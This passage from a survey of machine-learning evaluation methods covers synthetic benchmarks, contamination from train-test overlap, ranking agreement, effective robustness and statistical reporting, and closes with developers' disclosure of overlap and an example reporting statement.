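The kernel determines how closely the values at any two times are related, so a periodic kernel gives a series that repeats.

TimesFM's synthetic series are built from trends made of straight segments, a standard statistical process called ARMA, sine waves and cosine waves. The generator switches each component on or off at random and adds the active ones with random weights. According to Sprangers and colleagues, the training data includes about three million of these series and gives synthetic series a 20% weight.

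Suppose a researcher tests TimesFM on a rising line plus a sine wave. If each ingredient is included half the time, one in 16 of TimesFM's synthetic training series, or about 190,000, consists of just a trend and a sine wave. A test series generated with a new random seed would still resemble these. Sundial and Time-MoE also trained on KernelSynth series, and Toto's recipe is similar to TimesFM's. The SynForecast library includes KernelSynth as a ready-made generator, so someone building a test could unknowingly choose one that was used for training.

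A language model that writes a test may also be one of the models being tested. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models write and grade translation tests, and each model ranked itself first. Part of this advantage came from the texts, which had each model's own style even when the model was prompted for variety. More varied texts reduced the bias but did not remove it.

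*Silencer* (2025) measures this bias by comparing the author's score with those of reference models on the same test, so that the test's difficulty cancels out. *BenchBench* (2026) reports that models usually had only a modest advantage on tests written by models from their own family. Test builders can avoid the bias by using several unrelated models as authors and scoring each one only on items the others wrote.

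### Pictures that look artificial

Generated images contain traces that neural networks can detect. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a classifier identified with 100% accuracy which of four generators had made a picture, even after blurring. These traces could affect other models' answers, though this result does not show that they do.

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) shows how much a shared generator can inflate a score. A classifier trained on images from Stable Diffusion 3.0 was 92.6% accurate on new images from the same generator and 39.4% accurate on real photographs. For a classifier trained on Qwen images, the figures were 97.9% and 9.9%. A model whose pretraining corpus includes many images from the test's generator may have a similar but smaller advantage.

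The artificial look of generated images can lower a model's score if it has not trained on such images. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge, compared models' accuracy on real photographs and parallel sets of generated images. Accuracy was 21.3 points lower on images from an older Google generator than on the photographs, but only 1.7 points lower on images from its successor. A researcher who had used only the older generator might have attributed the 21.3-point drop to a lack of cultural knowledge.

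The cause of a lower score is harder to identify if the generated pictures also differ from real ones in content. *What's in Common?* (2025) reports that models did worse on synthetic scenes than on real ones, but the synthetic scenes also had unusual backgrounds and object sizes, such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control.

### Items that are too easy or have no clear answer

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to recreate two reading tests: CondaQA, which covers negation, and DROP, which covers reasoning about quantities. After the researchers had improved the prompts over many rounds, one of them judged 72.8% of the generated CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the generated DROP questions valid. To remove ambiguous questions, they had three people answer each one and kept it only if two agreed.

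Other language researchers generally liked the generated material at least as much as the human-written originals, because it followed the instructions more closely. But it was usually easier for the models. On DROP, o3-mini scored 90.9 on the generated questions and 74.3 on the originals, and the other four models also scored at least 15 points higher on the generated questions. Checking that items are valid therefore doesn't show that they are as hard as the originals.

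### Tests that enter later training data

A test builder who still has the generator can check whether a model has trained on a published test by generating new items with the same settings and comparing the model's scores on the two sets. If the model gets 85% on the published items and 70% on the new ones, it has probably trained on copies of the published items.

Even if the two scores are equal, the developer may have trained on other output from the same generator, which would raise both. To check for this, the test builder also has to change the generator, because gains from such training may not carry over to other kinds of generated data, as in Qu and Xie's fine-tuning experiment.

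### Separating the causes with control tests

A control test differs from the main test in only one respect. Suppose a model has these scores:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real items, familiar | 80% |
| Generated items, familiar | 72% |
| Generated items with the left-out factor | 55% |

The total drop is 25 points, which divides into two parts:

80 − 55 = (80 − 72) + (72 − 55) = 8 + 17.

Eight points come from the data being generated, and 17 from the left-out factor. This holds only if the two generated sets are equally hard in every other way. There are several ways to check:

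- Ask people to answer both sets. If they get 95% and 92%, up to 3 of the 17 points may come from difficulty. This check is imperfect because the left-out items may be unfamiliar to people too.
- Test a control model that did train on the left-out factor. If it scores 78% and 74%, the left-out items are about 4 points harder anyway, which leaves 13 points for the factor.
- For time series, compare the errors of a simple forecasting method on the two sets.
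- Count the faulty items. If 10% of the left-out items have no correct answer, the model's accuracy on the sound ones is 55/0.9, or 61%. If the familiar set has no such faults, the factor's effect shrinks from 17 points to 11.

The division also assumes that artificial pictures lower the model's score by 8 points in both sets. The drop could be larger for the left-out items, because generators often draw unusual things badly. Testing the model on a small set of real left-out items would show whether it is. If the model gets 63% on them, the drop from artificial pictures is again 8 points and the assumption holds. If it gets 70%, that drop is 15 points, and the factor itself accounts for only 10.

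The 17-point difference is also subject to random error. Its 95% margin of error is about 6 points with 500 items in each generated set and 13 points with 100.

### Whether generated tests rank models as real tests do

A generated test may put models in the right order even if its absolute scores are wrong. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) treats correct ordering as the minimum requirement for a synthetic benchmark. Researchers usually measure it in one of three ways. Pairwise agreement is the share of model pairs that the generated and real tests put in the same order, so guessing gives 50% on average. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so without ties, a τ of 0.5 means 75% agreement. Spearman's correlation compares the models' positions in the two rankings. For both τ and Spearman's correlation, 1 means the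 rankings are identical and 0 means they show no overall tendency to agree or disagree.

Several recent studies compare the rankings directly:

- Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Benchmarking*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write test prompts and grade the answers. They compared the results with human rankings.
- Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had language models write questions about documents for which human-written questions already existed.
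- *RealityBench* (2026) compares 22 models on synthetic and real pictures in three tasks, such as reading a tape measure.
- Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SPBench*, compared methods for cleaning up seismic recordings on simulated and field data. They trained each method separately on each kind of data.
- Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvalBuilder*, gave five language models 16 hours each to build a cheap substitute for each of two programming benchmarks.

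| Study | Agreement with the real ranking |
|---|---|
| Pombal and colleagues, general chat and questions about images | 84–86% of pairs |
| Pombal and colleagues, translation | 79% of pairs |
| Majurski and Matuszek | Spearman 0.91 |
| *RealityBench* | Spearman 0.63–0.79 |
| *SPBench*, four tasks | τ from 0.24 to 0.73 |
| Zhu and colleagues, ten generated benchmarks | 40–69% of pairs |

The results range from good to no better than chance. One likely reason is that models of very different ability are easier to rank. Majurski and Matuszek tested models of widely differing sizes and averaged over many datasets, while Zhu's team compared ten fairly strong models. In Majurski and Matuszek's study, a language model had also reworded most of the human-written questions, which may have made the two tests more alike.

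The grader matters as well. When Pombal's team replaced Claude with small open models, agreement on English chat fell to as low as 63%.

A test can also work only for the models its builder used to tune it. In Zhu's study, the builders knew the true scores of seven models, while three others were hidden from them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench Verified correctly ordered 70% of the pairs of known models, but only 14% of the pairs that included a hidden model. That is a clear failure, though the 14% comes from only three hidden models.

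Whether generated and human questions rank systems similarly can depend on how the systems differ. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested systems that look up documents before answering. When the systems differed only in how they retrieved documents, the two sets of questions ranked them similarly, with an average τ of 0.84 on one measure of answer quality. When the systems used different language models, the rankings often disagreed and were sometimes reversed. GPT-4o wrote the generated questions and reference answers, and the researchers suspect that its style favoured some models. The generated questions were also more specific than those from real users.

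The same model may rank first on real and synthetic images even when the full ranking and the models' errors differ. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) compares four models that look for road debris in drone images. Gemini came first in all 10,000 random subsamples of the synthetic images, but the order of all four models matched their order on real images in only 71% of the subsamples. Rex-Omni, one of the other three, raised about two false alarms per real image and ten per synthetic image.

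The results of Gill's team are also mixed. The five models ranked in the same order on the original and generated versions of DROP. On CondaQA, the researchers also counted how often a model answered a question correctly for all four versions of a passage. By this measure, Llama 3.3 came first on the original test and last on the generated one. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 43 or 44 groups of passages, so each has a standard error of 7 to 8 points, and some of the reversal could be due to chance.

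#### Synthetic test data for a different population

van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, used synthetic tables to estimate accuracy where real test data are scarce. They trained a generator on the real test set, produced extra records for small groups of people, and tested the model on those. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as race and sex, the average error of the accuracy estimates was 11.9, compared with 20.3 when they used only the real test data.

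They also estimated how well models trained on American cancer patients would do on British ones. They took a few basic statistics about the British patients, such as their ages, and used the generator to fill in the rest of each record from patterns in the American data. The average error of the estimated accuracy was 0.023, compared with 0.258 when they used the American test score. The synthetic data also gave the correct ranking of the models, which the American test data did not.

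This worked because they assumed only the mix of patients had changed. If the same tumour responded differently to treatment in Britain, a generator trained on American data could not reproduce that difference. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method can also fail with only a handful of real records. The models they tested were trained only on the American data. If a test set resembles a pretrained model's training data, a generator fitted to that test set would produce more data like it, so the method would not remove the overlap.

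A generated test may rank models in the same order as a public benchmark without measuring generalisation. If overlap between training and test data inflates some models' scores on the benchmark, the generated test may share that inflation. It is better to compare the rankings on the familiar generated items, where they should match. If the order then changes on the left-out items, the change may reflect a real difference in generalisation.

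### What a drop on altered problems shows

Researchers disagree about whether a lower score on altered problems shows that a model cannot reason. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models they tested were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. In *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Ivanova and colleagues objected that chance could explain much of the variation in scores.

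This objection is partly right. Each version of the test had only 100 problems, so the score of a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of up to 4 points. Scores on the 50 altered sets could range from about 71% to 89% by chance, and a drop of 3 points from the original would mean little for any one model. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, as 17 × 48 is harder than 10 × 20.

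Chance could explain why most of the models' scores fell, because the results were not independent. Every model answered the same 100 original problems, and if those happened to be slightly easier than their altered versions, all the models would seem to get worse. Chance cannot explain the much larger drops after the researchers added an irrelevant clause. Those drops show that the models were easily distracted, but we would need to give people the same problems to know how unusual that is.

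A second dispute concerned puzzles that were impossible to solve. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models' accuracy collapsed as they made puzzles larger. One puzzle asks how to get pairs of people across a river without breaking certain rules. Lawsen pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that this puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the researchers had counted these cases as failures.

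Lawsen also objected to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, because the models had to list every move. The shortest solution for N discs has 2^N − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs. At ten tokens per move, the answer would take about 330,000 tokens, more than the tested models could write. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that would print the moves, the models did well.

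*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) partly supports each side. Models solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. But they struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they were allowed to solve it in stages. Eight discs need only 255 moves, so answer length cannot fully explain the difficulty.

The objections also apply to tests of today's much stronger models, because chance, harder arithmetic, impossible items and limits on output can all lower a score even when the model generalises.

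### Minimum checks before using a generated test

1. Name the training corpus and the left-out factor, and compare the corpus with the generator's own training data or formulas.
2. Have people answer a random sample from each generated set, or run a solver on puzzles, and remove items without one clear answer. If a random sample of 200 contains no faulty items, the true rate is probably below 1.5%.
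3. Report scores for real familiar, generated familiar and generated left-out items, with margins of error.
4. Check that the two generated sets are equally hard, preferably with a control model that trained on the left-out factor.
5. Repeat the test with an unrelated generator, and see whether the gap between familiar and left-out items remains.
6. Compare the order of several models on the real and generated familiar items, including some models of similar ability and some that played no part in building the test.
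7. Keep some items private, and generate a new batch for each new model.

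## Comparing models and reporting the result

Most evaluations compare several models, each with its own training corpus. An item missing from one model's corpus may appear in another's, so the same test can measure generalisation in the first model and recall in the second.

### Which items to leave out

Suppose two equally good models take a test with 40 easy questions and 60 hard ones. Each answers 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones correctly. Model A trained on copies of 30 of the easy questions, and Model B on none. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the copies did not help Model A.

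| Rule | Questions scored | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every question | 100 | 66% | 66% |
| Drop each model's own familiar questions | 70 for A, 100 for B | 56% | 66% |
| Drop every question familiar to either model | 70 | 56% | 56% |

Dropping copied questions separately for each model puts Model A 10 points behind only because its remaining questions are harder. If the copied questions had been hard, the same rule would have made Model A look better than it is.

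*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers nevertheless use this rule. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched the training data for three random 50-character pieces of each test item, discarded the items with a match and recalculated the score. Alibaba used a similar method for Qwen2. This gives a rough idea of whether copies inflated one model's score, but the recalculated scores of different models are not comparable. When Meta tested Llama 3.1, it set a separate overlap threshold for each dataset, choosing the one that showed the largest significant gain from overlap. Choosing the largest of several noisy estimates tends to overstate the gain.

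Dropping every question that any model has trained on gives all the models the same test. The ranking is fair for the remaining questions, but they may be more obscure than the original set, so an accuracy of 56% on them is a poor estimate of accuracy on the whole benchmark. The set also shrinks as more models are added, as it did for the public forecasting datasets, and the organisers then have to recalculate every earlier score.

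This rule also favours secretive developers. If a third developer discloses nothing, questions that overlap with its model's training data stay in the test, while those that overlap with Model A's are removed. A leaderboard should list such models separately and mark their overlap as unknown instead of treating it as zero.

The remaining option is to keep all the items and report familiar and unfamiliar ones separately. With two models there are four groups: new to both, familiar only to A, familiar only to B, and familiar to both. Let d be A's lead on items new to both, and let g_A and g_B be the points that familiarity adds for each model. Then

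A's lead on items familiar only to A = d + g_A

A's lead on items familiar only to B = d − g_B.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives g_A + g_B. If A leads by 12 points in one group and trails by 3 in the other, the two models' gains from familiarity add up to 15 points. Differences in difficulty cancel because both models answer the same items, but the calculation assumes that d is the same in every group.

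Grouping test items by which models they are new to can produce small groups, and the number of groups doubles with each added model, reaching 1,024 for ten models. A leaderboard can avoid this by publishing each model's answer and overlap score for every item, so that readers can compare any two models on the items new to both. Each pair is then compared on a different set of items, so model A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

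Whatever rule organisers use, they should set it before they see the scores. They should also expect closely matched models to swap ranks when items are removed. This happened in the recomputed rankings for tables, where overlap had no visible effect.

### Effective robustness

Researchers also compare models by how much better they do on shifted data than their ordinary accuracy would predict. This measure, effective robustness, comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). To calculate it, researchers test many baseline models on an ordinary test and a shifted one, and fit a trend β that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. For a model f,

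effective robustness = (f's accuracy on the shifted test) − β(f's accuracy on the ordinary test).

CLIP's 36-point lead on ImageNet-Sketch, described earlier, was a figure of this kind. In the 2020 study, most of the models that stood out at high accuracy had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, but some models trained on extra data did not stand out.

The result depends on which test counts as ordinary. Suppose Model I trained on ImageNet and Model Y on YFCC, the public photo collection, and that a held-out test exists for each dataset:

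| | ImageNet test | YFCC test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model I | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Model Y | 50% | 70% | 50% |

Suppose models trained on ImageNet always score 20 points lower on the shifted data than on ImageNet. That trend predicts 30% shifted accuracy for Model Y, which scores 50%, so its effective robustness is +20 points, while Model I's is 0. If YFCC is the ordinary test instead, and models trained on YFCC show the same 20-point drop, Model I's effective robustness is +20 points and Model Y's is 0, although the two models are equally accurate on the shifted data.

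*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found this reversal in real models. It compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. Whichever dataset supplied the ordinary test, the models trained on the other one seemed more robust, because their low scores on that test lowered the scores predicted for them on ImageNetV2.

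They proposed using one ordinary test for each training dataset. If x and y are a model's accuracies on two such tests, the predicted accuracy p on the shifted test comes from

logit(p) = w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

In the invented example, a simpler version without the logits, p = (x + y)/2 − 10, predicts 50% for both models, so neither has an advantage. Shi and colleagues fitted their formula to models trained on one dataset, the other, or a mixture. YFCC and LAION have captions instead of class labels, so they built the ordinary tests by matching captions to ImageNet's class names. The table shows their comparison of ImageNet with 15 million LAION images, averaged over four shifted tests unless it names one:

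| Measure | ImageNet as the only ordinary test | ImageNet and LAION tests |
|---|---|---|
| Effective robustness of ImageNet models | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| Effective robustness of LAION models | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Variation explained on ImageNet-R (R²) | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Variation explained on ImageNet-Sketch (R²) | 0.28 | 0.94 |

Averages near zero are partly to be expected, because the researchers fitted the formula to these same models. Models left out of the fit are a better test. For publicly released CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 to 1.3 points, though it was still 7.5 on ImageNet-R.

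Shi and colleagues concluded that CLIP models are no more robust, in this sense, than standard classifiers. CLIP can still be much better at recognising sketches, but LAION contains many drawings, so accuracy on a LAION test already reflects some of what a model learned from them. An effective robustness of zero means a model does about as well on sketches as its accuracy on its own kind of data predicts. Shi and colleagues' conclusion agrees with the retraining experiments, in which CLIP lost most of its advantage on renditions when it was trained without them.

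The method requires access to the training data of every model in the comparison, so it cannot be used for comparisons that include closed models. Each additional dataset also needs its own ordinary test and many more trained models.

### Intervals, pairs and clusters

A single item can dominate an average. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's electricity group originally had 47 series, including the Danish hydropower series they later excluded, which was zero apart from one reading of 0.000001. The two neural networks' errors on that series raised their averages for the group from a little above 1 to roughly 1.3 million and 8.5 million.

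Average ranks are much less sensitive to any single series. With 13 models, the best model on each series gets rank 1 and the worst gets rank 13, so one of the 47 series can change a model's average rank by at most 12/47, or about 0.26.

Ranks also need margins of error. A common choice is the Nemenyi test, which treats two of k models as distinguishable over N series only if their average ranks differ by more than

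q √(k(k + 1) / (6N)),

where q is about 3.31 for 13 models at the 5% level. The threshold is 0.82 ranks with 500 series and 2.69 with 46. By this formula, ten of the other twelve models tie with Theta, the top-ranked method on electricity. Moghadasi and Ghaderi report only six ties, so their intervals seem to be too narrow.

Ranks ignore the size of the differences between models. On monthly Wikipedia views, Moirai 2.0 had the best average rank (5.15), but Chronos-2 had a lower average error (0.620 against 0.629). Reporting both figures shows readers when the best model depends on the measure.

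When two models answer the same questions, a paired test is usually more sensitive than comparing their margins of error. Suppose that, of 500 questions, both models get 380 right, only A gets 45 right, only B gets 25 right, and both miss 50. A scores 85% and B scores 81%. Treating the scores as independent gives the 4-point difference a standard error of 2.4 points, which is too large for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The paired calculation uses only the 70 questions on which the models disagree and gives a standard error of 1.7 points, which makes the difference significant.

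Moghadasi and Ghaderi used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for forecast errors, which often include a few huge values. The test replaces the sizes of the paired differences with ranks, which limits the influence of those values. They compared the best model in each group with every other model, and applied Holm's correction because running twelve tests makes a false alarm more likely than running one. To count as significant, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11, and so on.

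These calculations treat the items as independent, but items from one source tend to be right or wrong together. If every source supplies m items and the correlation between items from the same source is r, the standard error of a model's score grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)r).

If a test has 500 questions, 20 from each of 25 documents, a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same document makes the confidence interval 2.2 times as wide as it would be if the questions were independent. The test is only as informative as about 104 independent questions. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole documents instead of single questions when they calculate the interval.

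Repeated attempts at the same task are clustered too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Fable 5.1 a score of 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, from ten attempts at each of 70 tasks. If the 700 attempts were independent, the standard error would be 1.9 points, but Anthropic reports 3.5 to 4.5 points for the models it tested. On about two thirds of the tasks, each model succeeded in either at least 80% or at most 20% of its attempts, so further attempts would add little information and more tasks would help more.

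Even a precise average can mislead if it combines different domains. TimesFM leads Chronos by an average of 0.38 ranks over all the series, but by 0.53 on the Wikipedia series and 0.09 on the others, so the average would change if the test had fewer Wikipedia series. Moghadasi and Ghaderi add that benchmarks tend to include well-published domains, which are also the most likely to be in a training corpus. Results for each domain should therefore appear beside any overall score.

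### Should developers publish overlap figures?

Developers often keep their training data private, and other people choose the tests. Zhang and colleagues argue that outsiders therefore cannot interpret a score on a public test unless the developer releases the training data or publishes overlap figures. They compare these figures to the confidence intervals that statisticians routinely publish. As an example, they cite GPT-4. OpenAI claimed in its original report that there was no contamination on programming problems from Codeforces, but an outside check then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the recent ones.

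One survey examined the main models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Only nine developers met the survey's standard, four by releasing their training data and five by publishing an overlap analysis or details of how they had filtered the data. Three of those five supplied the necessary information only after the researchers contacted them.

There are several arguments against a duty to publish:

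- **Training data are private.** Zhang and colleagues proposed that test builders publish a search program, which developers run on their own data and which returns only an overlap score for each item.
- **There is no standard measure.** In their example, a 12-word sentence has three of its ten three-word runs in the corpus. Its overlap is 100% if one match is enough, 30% by runs and 58% by words.
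- **Low figures can be falsely reassuring.** Searches for shared wording miss paraphrases and translations, and also count harmless stock phrases as overlap.
- **Other safeguards exist.** Test builders can use private or new questions, or mark their files so that developers can filter them out. But private tests require trust in whoever runs them, and new questions soon become old.

In practice, developers have lacked incentives to use the shared procedure. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest in it, but few others did. Writer ran the program on 27 test sets and found some overlap in 13. Almost all the participating developers were willing to share scores for individual items, but not the items' identities. Outsiders can calculate a total from those scores, but they would need the identities to find the items that are new to both models in a comparison.

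In 2026, Anthropic's reporting on overlap varied between models. Its April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview had a section on contamination, according to the online summary *Section 6*. *Benchmark Contamination*, another page of the same notes, explains that a Claude model compared each SWE-bench solution with the original fix and scored it from 0 to 1 for signs of memorisation. Mythos Preview's gains remained at every threshold for excluding suspicious solutions. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a test with images, because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination.

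The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on contamination, and gives three SWE-bench scores without overlap figures. It does warn that "some contamination cannot be ruled out" for ArXivMath, a set of 49 problems taken from research abstracts posted in June 2026. The models' training data run to the same month, and Anthropic had not checked for overlap.

Testing a model on an exam held after its training data ended can provide stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7 on one such exam, the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, up from 69.3 for its predecessor. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) concludes that the exam's date rules out contamination. The date does rule out copies of the exam, but the training data may still include many earlier olympiad problems with similar solutions.

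Published statements also help outsiders hold developers accountable. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic first wrote that it had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. It then corrected this to say that it had also trained on the public test set. The scores came from a semi-private set that it had not trained on.

### If the training data cover every common task

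A user who needs a model to read invoices may not care whether it generalises or has simply trained on thousands of similar invoices. On this view, developers should extend the training data to cover everything people commonly ask for, rather than aim for good performance on unfamiliar data. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that overlap between training and test data is "not necessarily a negative".

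But the developer is then making a claim about what the training data covers, and should say so. "The model reads invoices accurately" might become "the model is 95% accurate on the invoice formats in its training data, which make up 97% of this company's invoices". The user also needs to know the model's accuracy on the other 3%. If that is 40%, overall accuracy is 93%. At another company, where 30% of invoices have unfamiliar formats, overall accuracy would be 79%.

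Coverage of common tasks also leaves out rare ones, which may matter most. The weather models trained without strong cyclones had normal average accuracy but failed on the most dangerous storms. New formats and new kinds of event will keep appearing, so a developer has to check the claim repeatedly. Outsiders can check it only if they know what the training data contain, so disclosure is more important on this view. Moghadasi and Ghaderi advise users to ask whether their own data resemble the model's training data before asking which model is best.

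### An example of a reporting statement

A report also has to give the test conditions. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, point out that laboratories often run the same benchmark with different versions, tools or settings. For an invented comparison of two language models, a short statement could read:

> We gave Model A and Model B the same 600 questions about 40 equipment manuals, with identical prompts and no search tools. Both developers searched all their training data for each question, by wording and by meaning. They found matches for 240 questions in at least one model's training data, and no matches for the other 360 in either. On the 360 new questions, Model A scored 71% and Model B 66%, a paired difference of 5 points (95% interval from resampling whole manuals: −1 to 11), so we cannot say which is better. On the other 240, Model A scored 84%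 and Model B 86%. Both training corpora include other manuals from the same manufacturers, so these results show how the models perform on new questions in a familiar domain, not on an unfamiliar kind of document. We have published every answer and overlap score, labelled by question, so that others can apply a different exclusion rule.
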